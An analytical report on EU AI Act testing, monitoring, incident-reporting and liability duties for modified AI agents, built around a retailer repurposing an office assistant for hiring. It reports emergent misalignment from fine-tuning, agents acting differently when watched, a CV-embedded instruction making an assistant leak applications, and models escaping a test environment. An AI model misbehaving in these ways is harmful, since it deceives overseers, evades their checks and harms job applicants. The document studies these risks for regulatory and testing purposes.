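The AI Act contains no general duty to align an agent, and the voluntary code of practice for model developers covers misalignment only where it could cause large-scale harm. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act relies on substitutes for alignment in high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life.

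Accuracy is hard to measure without a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities may lead to different decisions. Ranking applicants raises the same problem, because two good managers could rank the same ten people differently. The retailer could measure how often the assistant agrees with its managers, but an assistant that copied their prejudices would then score well. Measuring consistency adds little, because testers usually measure how much accuracy or robustness varies over time, and an agent can be consistently wrong.

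Robustness comes closer to alignment because it concerns how an agent behaves when conditions change. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from contact with people or other systems, but the solutions it mentions are technical, such as backups and fail-safe plans. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the article largely leaves out agents that change their objectives or pursue a goal by unintended means. An authority could read "errors" more broadly, but the technical standard that should explain the requirement is still unfinished.

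The duty to manage risks under Article 9 fills part of this gap. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but only those that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. If an assistant classed as high-risk might read private messages to do its job better, its provider must address that privacy risk, for example by limiting which mailboxes the assistant can open. But Article 9 does not apply if the way the assistant pursues its goal only wastes the company's money.

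Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. This is the Act's most direct requirement to examine how a model behaves, but the developer evaluates its own model before most customers have changed anything.

### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Experiments with fine-tuning provide the best evidence that a modification can invalidate earlier tests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

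How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) explain in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen before the experiment, the rate was 6%. A model trained on secure code did not show the effect, which suggests that the content of the examples caused it, rather than fine-tuning itself.

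Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the result for GPT-4o and then tried to reproduce it in 12 open models. Twice for each model, they trained one copy on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two completed 240 sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned both times, while three others did so once.

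Other training material can have a larger effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8% of the time after fine-tuning on medical material, 34.5% after financial material and 27.3% after sports material.

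Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models, including some of the newest, after fine-tuning each on 13 different datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their score shows how much of the possible deterioration actually occurred:

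score = (rate after training − rate before training) ÷ (1 − rate before training)

If a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, the score would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with most models between 0.19 and 0.31.

The two newest models had the lowest scores, but this does not yet show that newer models are safe to modify. The training method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain its result. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception, which was already common before training.

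Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. The training data may explain part of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code, which also had little visible effect on the smaller models that Domingues and colleagues tested with Betley's eight questions.

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad examples, and a retailer that fine-tunes a model on its staff manuals faces less risk. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same questions with good answers, behaviour hardly changed. But harmless data can cause a different problem. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets unintentionally made models less safe.

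A company therefore cannot tell from the subject of its training data which old tests are still valid. If the office assistant's supplier fine-tunes the model to write better sales emails, the supplier should also retest how the assistant handles confidential documents.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping the training earlier often prevented misalignment, because the models usually learned the new task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, an earlier version had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. However, someone has to test the model during training to find that version. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to the intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they made smaller changes at each training step instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

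### Why a good result can be misleading

Repeating the original tests is not always enough. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after applying common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data. The models did well on standard tests but could still misbehave in contexts that resembled their training data, although the remedies reduced misbehaviour there too. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore needs both general tests and tests that resemble the model's training data and planned use.

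A single overall score can also hide the behaviour that matters most. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. An employer that relied on the eight questions would have missed the change most likely to harm job applicants.

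The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because AI models graded the answers and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once. But the finding that one score can hide several different problems does not depend on the exact figures.

Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that agents can also behave differently when they expect to be watched, and that a model's explanation of its reasoning may not match what shaped its behaviour. A tester should therefore check what the agent did, such as which files it opened, rather than rely on its own account.

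### Testing a model is not the same as testing an agent

The fine-tuning experiments graded written answers, but an agent also acts. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, while an agent can cause harm directly. They argue that an agent's safety depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. A model may correctly say in a chat that applicants' details are confidential, but to test the agent, someone has to give it a mailbox and see whether it attaches an applicant's CV to the wrong email.

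Tests showing that a model cannot do something can also become outdated without retraining. Williams and colleagues describe research on ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools or organising its work with other software. Most of these methods improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A developer's finding that its model could not complete a dangerous task alone may not hold once a supplier gives the model a browser and lets it check its own work.

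Few companies publish tests of the complete agent. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with their developers.

| What companies published | Number of agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 |
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
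| Results from tests of the agent's capabilities | 9 |

Companies may have run tests without publishing them, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves. But customers cannot rely on results they have never seen. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

The four agents with their own evaluations were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Each came from a company that also develops the underlying model and could therefore test the two together. The office assistant's supplier builds on another company's model, as most agent suppliers do. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents were missing the most safety information, at 66%. Many of these platforms let customers choose the safeguards, so a customer may choose a combination that nobody has tested.

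### Which tests lapse after a change?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep its risk management up to date and maintain suitable performance, so in practice it has to repeat any test that a change has made unreliable. The Act does not list which tests to repeat. If the change is a substantial modification, the system also needs a new conformity assessment.

The table applies these rules to each part of an agent. "High-risk provider" means the provider of the complete high-risk system. This includes the retailer once it has taken on that role and the high-risk rules have begun to apply.

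| What changes | Which tests lapse | Who can repeat them | Who must repeat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Nearly all tests of behaviour, including refusals, bias and use of tools | The developer for the model, the supplier for the agent, and the deploying business for its own task | The high-risk provider; also the developer, for the systemic risks of its own new versions |
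| Instructions | Accuracy, bias and respect for limits in the new task | Whoever wrote the instructions, using a test copy of the agent | The high-risk provider |
| Tools | Tests of complete tasks, of hostile content and of the damage a mistake could do | The supplier, or the business that connects the tool | The high-risk provider; also the manufacturer of an installed program, for cybersecurity, if it adds the tool |
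| Permissions | Tests that assumed human approval or narrower access | The business that grants the permission, with logs from the supplier | The high-risk provider |
| Safeguards | Tests of misuse and hijacking, and any other result that relied on the safeguard | The company that operates the safeguard | The high-risk provider; also the developer, for systemic risks, and the provider of any AI system, for the banned sexual images |

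Sun and colleagues propose a definition under which only a change to the weights alters the model itself. Such a change also affects everything built on that model. When the developer installs a new version of the model, the supplier should repeat its tests of the assistant, and the retailer should rank a set of sample applications again. The retailer does not have to check whether the new version could help with a cyberattack, because that remains the developer's job.

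Responsibility is less clear when a supplier fine-tunes the model, because almost all fine-tuning falls below the compute threshold at which the supplier would become a model provider. Unless the fine-tuned model becomes part of a high-risk system, the AI Act may not require anyone to check whether fine-tuning has made it less safe.

Some tests remain valid after the model changes because they do not depend on it. Nannini and colleagues identify restricting an agent's privileges outside the model as a particular cybersecurity challenge for agents. For example, a test of whether the mail server rejects every command to delete a message still holds with a new model. But if the assistant is only instructed not to delete messages, someone has to test this again with each new model. Suppliers can avoid a lot of retesting by enforcing the most important limits in ordinary software.

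Testing each change separately can miss dangers that arise when changes are combined. It may be safe to let the assistant read messages from strangers, and safe to let it pay invoices that an employee has entered. With both permissions, it might pay a false invoice sent by a stranger. After adding a tool or permission, a company should test complete tasks that use it together with the existing ones.

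Most of the duties in the table's last column do not apply to the ordinary office assistant and do not yet apply to the retailer's hiring tool. The ban on generating certain sexual images is an exception. The General Product Safety Regulation may also require tests if private users can buy the assistant and it could injure someone.

Even under the high-risk rules, the company that must repeat a test may not know about the change. Suppose a retailer buys a high-risk hiring system from a specialist vendor and gives it access to one more mailbox. If this is not a substantial modification, the vendor remains the provider, but only the retailer knows what is in the mailbox. Gardhouse and colleagues find that, to help ensure performance, the Act requires only logging and monitoring from deployers. This worries them because deployers may have the most control over an agent in use.

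### Should each company test what it controls?

The AI Act makes the retailer the provider of its hiring tool because the retailer gave the assistant a new purpose, but the retailer may be unable to repeat many of the necessary tests. An alternative is to make each company responsible for testing the parts it controls, whoever made the last change.

Gardhouse and colleagues offer two arguments for this approach. They warn that risk management suffers when the companies responsible for it lack practical control, and cite the US experience of software companies shifting risks onto their customers. They also consider it more efficient for a developer to fix some problems once, in the model, than for every supplier to build its own safeguard. One such problem is a model repeating sensitive information from its training data.

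Williams and colleagues address the same problem for companies that modify models. They would first require the original developer to reduce the risks of later modifications. Modifiers would have their own duties only if they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level and regulating them would meaningfully reduce that risk. This is close to a test of control because it depends on what a company can do to the model.

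They also suggest using safety cases to divide the testing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would allow a margin for likely modifications and specify which changes fall outside it. A company that modified the agent within that margin could rely on the developer's safety case, but it might have to produce its own if it went further. For example, a supplier that removed an approval step on which the developer had relied would have to show that its agent was still safe.

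If each company tested what it controls, the work for the office assistant would be fairly clearly divided. The developer would test each new version of the model and tell the supplier which behaviour had changed. The supplier would test the assistant with the tools and standard settings it offers. The retailer would test its instructions, its choice of permissions and the resulting rankings, but would no longer have to find out how the developer checked the training data.

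Control is a better basis for assigning duties for agents than the size of the developer, because a ten-person supplier can decide whether thousands of customers' agents may send payments without approval. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, recent laws in California and New York put heavier duties on large developers, which avoids the difficulty of classifying each system but can miss capable agents from smaller companies.

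### When several companies share control

The main problem with this approach is that companies often share control of the same behaviour. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on HubSpot's business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which fully controls or sees the other's contribution. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the office assistant follows it and sends them the other applications. The developer trained a model that followed the instruction, the supplier let the assistant send attachments, and the retailer gave it access to the whole mailbox. Each could reasonably say that another company should have tested for this.

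The current rule usefully gives the authorities and the rejected applicants one company to approach. A better rule would keep a single provider responsible for the complete agent and require the other companies to carry out the tests that only they can do. The provider would collect the results and test how the parts work together. Article 25 already requires some suppliers to provide information and access, but it does not clearly require them to repeat a test when they change their part.

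A supplier might also try to avoid its duty by letting customers switch off every safeguard and then arguing that the customers were responsible for the result. To prevent this, the supplier should have to test each setting it offers, including the least safe one. The supplier might respond to this rule by banning more modifications than necessary, and Williams and colleagues warn that excessive restrictions could hold back innovation.

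### Can small companies repeat the tests?

Williams and colleagues also doubt that many companies that modify models could test them well. A company that uses a model over the internet may not be able to examine it, and may weaken a safeguard without noticing. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, which might leave the market or ignore the rules. By late 2023, more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them. If all companies that modify models had to write safety cases, there might not be enough experts to write them properly or enough officials to check them.

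Rare faults make the problem worse, because finding them takes many tests. If the office assistant makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred batches of applications, a retailer that tests twenty batches has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need to test about 300 batches to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. A personnel department is unlikely to run that many tests by hand every time the model changes.

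These are good reasons to keep the duties of small companies narrow, but small companies can harm applicants too. Williams and colleagues suggest that duties should be proportionate to the modification, so that a company could add to the developer's documents instead of writing new ones. The supplier could also give customers automatic tests and a safe copy of the assistant to run them on. The retailer would then only have to add sample applications and decide which results were acceptable. A supplier with hundreds of customers could build the tests once, and each customer could rerun them after every update.

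## Who must monitor the agent once it is in use?

Tests cover a limited number of cases, and an agent in daily use soon encounters others. For high-risk systems, the AI Act therefore adds duties that continue after release. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance, while the business deploying it must monitor the system in use and pass on warnings.

### What the provider and the deploying business must do

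Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" gather data on its performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider cannot just wait for complaints, which would work badly for a hiring system because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

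The provider must describe its monitoring in a plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a binding template for the plan. In July 2026, the European Union replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their organisation. If the template arrives on that date, providers of hiring systems will have three months to use it before the rules start.

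Under the wording in RGPD's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If a vendor's instructions don't mention comparing results for different groups of applicants, the personnel department may not think to do it.

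The European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of these duties, adds that deployers must keep logs for at least six months and tell workers and their representatives when such a system is used in the workplace. They must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If the system presents a risk, deployers must warn the others involved and stop using it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024).

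A company can have all this on paper but be unable to prove that it works. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. An authority would want to know who reviews the system's output, what makes that person intervene and what happens next. Most mid-sized companies have record-keeping rules, but they often cannot show that the rules cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

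Article 26 works best when the provider and the deployer are different companies, because each can notice what the other misses. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, an article on a German law firm's blog, notes that a company takes on both roles when it puts an agent into service for its own purposes under its own name. The retailer that repurposed its office assistant will therefore be both provider and deployer, so it will write the instructions, follow them and report problems to itself.

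### Which duties apply already?

| Duty | Who has it | Which AI | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and serious incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Provider | High-risk systems | In practice, from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
| Following instructions, oversight, logs and warnings (Article 26) | Deploying business | High-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
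| Serious incident reports (Article 55) | Model developer | Models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Telling authorities about a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Provider | All AI systems | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Making sure people know they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Provider | Systems that interact directly with people | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Helping staff to understand AI (Article 4) | Provider and deploying business | All AI systems | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |

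Articles 72 and 73 are not in the part of the Act that the EU postponed, and *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still shows a starting date of 2 August 2026. But both articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The two articles therefore probably have nothing to apply to before then.

The EU's general market surveillance regulation requires providers to inform the authorities if they have reason to believe that their system presents a risk, but it does not require them to set up a monitoring system. Schnurr points out that the regulation covers every AI system within the scope of the AI Act.

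In December 2026, the AI Act does not require the retailer to monitor how its assistant ranks applicants. The supplier would have to report a risk it knew about, but it does not know that the retailer uses the assistant for hiring.

### A model update changes the rankings

Suppose the retailer starts using the assistant for hiring in January 2028, becomes its provider and completes the conformity assessment. On 6 March, the model developer installs a new version of the model. The assistant then starts ranking applicants with names common in an ethnic minority below others with the same experience. EU law forbids employers from discriminating on the basis of ethnic origin.

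The managers are unlikely to notice bias, because they see only ten names at a time. If three in ten equally qualified applicants belong to the minority, a fair ranking would on average put three of them in each top ten. If the new model puts in only two, a single list is no evidence of bias, because a fair ranking would include two or fewer about 38% of the time. Over thirty lists, however, the minority would get 60 places instead of 90, which would happen by chance far less than once in a thousand times. Somebody has to add up the lists to detect that shortfall.

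A quicker method is to repeat part of the original testing after each update by submitting identical CVs under different names. The retailer can do this without recording any real applicant's ethnic origin. Under a new Article 4a, companies may use such sensitive data to look for bias only if they cannot find it with other data, such as invented applications.

| Who | What they could notice | Must they report it? | To whom, and how fast? |
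|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | A pattern across many rankings | Yes, as provider | The national authority where the incident occurred, within 15 days at most |
| Agent supplier | Similar complaints from other customers | Not as an incident in the retailer's copy, but it must report a known risk in its own assistant | The authorities; also the retailer, if Article 25 or a contract requires it |
| Model developer | Bias in its own tests of the new model | Only if the model poses systemic risk and the developer learns of a serious incident | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay |
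| Rejected applicant | Usually just the rejection | No, but anyone can complain | A national authority |

The retailer has to report a "serious incident", which includes death, serious injury, serious damage and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Discriminatory rankings should qualify, since A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example.

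Under Article 73, the retailer must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the assistant caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. It has at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, and can send an incomplete report first. If the personnel department discovers the pattern on 3 April, the deadline is 18 April, six weeks after the update. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. This incident might be a widespread infringement if the retailer recruits with the tool in several EU countries.

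The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and notify the Commission immediately.

Meanwhile, the retailer has to investigate and correct the fault. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the assistant in a way that could hide the cause. The retailer can stop using the assistant to rank applicants at once, but the model is on the developer's servers, and Article 73 does not prohibit the developer from replacing it again. The retailer should therefore ask the developer straight away to preserve the current version.

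If the retailer had instead bought a high-risk hiring system from a specialist vendor, it would be only a deployer. The wording quoted by Blue Note Logic, a compliance website, would require the retailer to inform the vendor immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so the vendor could lose time if the retailer is slow to inform it.

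All these deadlines depend on somebody becoming aware of the incident, so a retailer that never compares the rankings will never miss a deadline. Article 72 counters the incentive not to monitor by making the failure to do so a breach in itself, but an authority would have to discover that breach.

### Where the warning can stop

Unless the supplier has excluded high-risk uses, it must tell a new provider about its assistant's known faults, but it may not know that there is a new provider. CERRE finds that the Act does not appear to directly require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. The retailer must register its hiring tool in the EU database, but no rule requires the supplier to search the database for its own customers.

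In practice, a retailer that prepares a conformity assessment properly will contact the supplier for the documents it needs. The gap matters more when staff gradually start using the assistant to compare applicants and nobody realises that the company may have become a provider. CERRE also doubts that a supplier with many customers can monitor all their uses. If modifiers had a duty to send the supplier a short notice, complying would take little effort and the supplier would know where to send its warnings.

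The supplier and the developer may also not learn of an incident. The retailer must report it to an authority, but Article 73 does not require the retailer to tell them, and it does not require them to help with the retailer's investigation. Schnurr explains that they must help only as far as Article 25(4) requires. The July amendment, however, introduced fines for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4), so a supplier bound by either paragraph now risks a fine if it ignores a request for logs.

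Other employers may be using the same assistant with the same new model. Schnurr proposes that suppliers share news of incidents found in other systems that use their product, and that the industry set up a common incident database like those in aviation and cybersecurity. CERRE (2025) suggests that cloud platforms hosting large numbers of models could be pivotal for monitoring risks, although the Act barely considers them. A platform knows which customers received the update, so it could warn them all on the same day without knowing what each one uses the model for.

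### What the model developer must report

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Developers that have signed the code of practice have agreed to deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the Commission has published a reporting template and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

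The duty applies whether or not the system built on the model is high-risk. If the retailer's rankings became discriminatory today, the developer could be the only company in the chain that had to file a serious incident report under the AI Act. But the developer would first have to find out about the incident, and the retailer has no duty to tell it.

Developers are much better placed to report incidents that start in their own systems. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could examine its own records of what the models had done. But to track discrimination at a customer's customer, a developer needs a channel for suppliers and deploying businesses to report it.

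### Private users

A person who uses an agent for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, so Article 26 duties such as keeping logs, assigning oversight and reporting incidents would not apply even if the agent were high-risk. The exemption resembles the consumer exception in product law, and it is reasonable because few people could carry out these duties at home. But it means the provider cannot rely on its private customers for information.

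The exemption for purely private use is narrow. According to Digitalisierung & Recht, it does not cover using an agent for a club. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 25, which can make any "other third party" a provider. A parent who asks an assistant to rank twenty applicants for a babysitting job is using it for recruitment. Requiring that parent to complete a conformity assessment as a provider would defeat the purpose of the exemption, so Article 25 should not cover purely private use either.

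By contrast, the terms of xAI's Grok Bot make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible, according to Digitalisierung & Recht, which cites the newsletter The Rundown AI. The agent has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States since 4 November 2026. It has to introduce itself as a virtual assistant acting for the customer.

If xAI offered the agent in the EU, such terms could not transfer its duties under the AI Act to a private user. As provider, xAI would have to design the agent so that people know they are talking to AI. Under non-binding Commission guidelines from July 2026, an agent that acts autonomously should also disclose who it is acting for, and calling it an "assistant" is not enough.

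EU law still leaves much of the agent's behaviour unmonitored. Booking a restaurant is not a high-risk use, so Article 72 would not require xAI to check whether the agent lies to the restaurant or agrees to a deposit the user never approved. xAI would have to inform the authorities if it had reason to believe the agent presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The American terms at least name someone responsible for each call, though that person may be unable to hear what the agent says.

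### When behaviour drifts

An agent's behaviour can also change gradually without an update, which engineers call behavioural drift. Suppose the assistant keeps notes on which applicants the managers choose, and the managers often choose people who live near the shop. After some months, the assistant begins to prefer applicants from certain districts. If those districts differ in ethnic make-up, it may discriminate even though nobody has changed the model or the instructions.

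Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. Article 12 of the Act supports this conclusion, since it requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify when they may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification. If drift leaves no trace, the provider cannot tell whether the agent in use is still the one it assessed.

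Article 43(4) allows planned changes to systems that keep learning, but only helps with drift that the provider can measure. As CERRE points out, the changes must stay within the limits in the risk assessment, so the provider has to be able to see when the agent crosses them. The allowance therefore doesn't help with the drift that Nannini and colleagues rule out, which the provider cannot measure.

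The conclusion depends on what "untraceable" means. It is right if the provider cannot detect that the agent has changed, but goes too far if the provider can measure the change and just cannot explain it. The retailer could give the assistant the same 200 invented applications every week and stop using it if the shortlisting rates for two groups differed by more than five percentage points. It might never find out which note in the assistant's memory caused a difference, but it would know whether the rankings were still within the limit.

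Companies can also trace much of the drift if they design for it. The supplier can save dated copies of the agent's memory and let the retailer compare them or restore an earlier one. The developer can keep each model version available under a fixed name for some months. Without these measures, the retailer would be responsible for changes it cannot date, so it should not use the agent to rank people.

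CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, partly because post-market monitoring applies anyway. This is reasonable only if the monitoring works, so an authority that accepts a broad list of planned changes should also expect frequent measurements.

### Which authority supervises the agent?

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the July amendment gives the AI Office sole authority over two groups. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

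For systems whose model comes from the same group, the European Union left several areas to national authorities:

- AI related to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices;
- critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by financial institutions, the police and border authorities; and
- the administration of justice.

If a model developer sells its own hiring agent, the AI Office also supervises that agent. The office assistant's supplier uses another company's model, so national authorities supervise the assistant unless it is part of a very large platform.

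Taking over the provider's role can change who supervises the system. Suppose the retailer had bought an assistant from a company that also trains the model. The AI Office would supervise that company, and a national authority would supervise the retailer as a deployer. If the retailer then turned its copy into a hiring tool, it would become the provider of a system built on another company's model, and supervision of that copy would probably move from the AI Office to the national authority.

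The wording leaves some doubt because it depends on who "developed" the system, and the retailer only wrote a page of instructions. National supervision is still the better result, because an investigation would concern the retailer's instructions and its treatment of local applicants, and the amendment already leaves the supervision of deployers outside the developer's corporate group to national authorities.

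The change would affect the incident of March 2028. The retailer would report to the authority in the country where the discrimination occurred. But if the new model caused the discrimination, that authority could not use the model rules to order the developer to correct the model, because only the Commission can enforce them. The authority would need the AI Office's help.

If the model developer had sold the hiring agent itself, it would report to the AI Office, which would inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. That may not be where the applicants live. A national authority that suspects such a provider of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, but it has to give detailed reasons and may wait up to four months to hear whether the Office will do so. That is a long time for an employer to keep using a discriminatory hiring tool,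 although the national authority can still check whether the employer is meeting its own duties as a deployer.

### Can the authorities do the work?

The AI Office has strong powers on paper. For the systems it supervises, it can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data or give it access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also appoint outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

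The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Stan reported in July 2026 that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The office as a whole is larger, but the amendment has added many AI systems to its work. The legislators evidently saw the problem, because they called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but they left the amount to the EU's budget.

National authorities have been slow to start, which contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules. Germany has chosen its telecoms and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which at least has experience supervising companies.

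Guidance on incident reporting is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft did not come out until 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Consultation on the draft ran until 7 November, and a final version had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

The authorities have another year before they must supervise hiring tools. Even with more staff, they will not be able to check how every employer that uses an office assistant ranks applicants with it, so they will rely heavily on complaints and companies' own reports. Applicants who do not know that software ranked them are unlikely to complain. The duty to inform applicants is therefore one of the most useful parts of the monitoring rules, but an employer that has not noticed its staff using an assistant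 for hiring will not inform them.

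## Who pays when a repurposed agent causes harm?

Authorities can fine a company whose agent injures someone, but the fine does not go to the injured person, who has to claim compensation separately. From 9 December 2026, the main EU law for such claims is the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It replaces a 1985 directive but keeps the basic rule of strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every care.

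### When and where the new rules apply

A directive works through national laws, and EU countries had until 9 December to change theirs. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany finished when its parliament passed the new act on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), while Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. At least four of the 27 countries were ready days before the deadline, and others may have finished since August.

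In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person usually cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which left products released on that day under neither directive, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. An agent released in 2025 stays under the old rules. But the directive treats a substantial modification as a new release, even if it results from an update or the system's own learning, so an agent that changes every week may soon come under the new rules.

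### Which losses count

Only people can claim under the directive, and only for three kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work; and
- loss or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

If an agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, but a shop cannot claim if an agent deletes its accounts. A person who suffers one of these harms can also claim for the financial losses that follow, such as medical bills and lost wages. National law determines whether they can also receive money for pain and suffering. Januschewsky notes that people will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage.

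The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. The exclusion of financial loss matters for agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its AI agent. The directive bans contract terms that exclude liability under it, but that ban does not help a customer who has only lost money.

### What makes an agent defective

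Software is a product under the directive however people obtain it, so an agent used in a browser counts as one, just as an installed program does. This avoids the dispute over whether general product safety law covers standalone software. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of other products that people will connect to it, and any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It therefore cannot defend itself by showing that an agent's dangerous behaviour came from its memory rather than its code.

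Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive is stricter here than the AI Act, which allows a supplier to avoid the high-risk rules on misuse by clearly excluding high-risk uses. Under the directive, an exclusion affects what the public can expect from the agent, but a court can still find the agent defective if people predictably ignore the exclusion and get hurt.

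A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. According to Reed Smith, Germany keeps this defence and Finland will continue to exclude it. For agents, the defence is likely to weaken over time because the test of available knowledge covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. If a supplier still updates its agent in 2029, its defence must account for what researchers have learned by then.

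### When a modifier becomes liable

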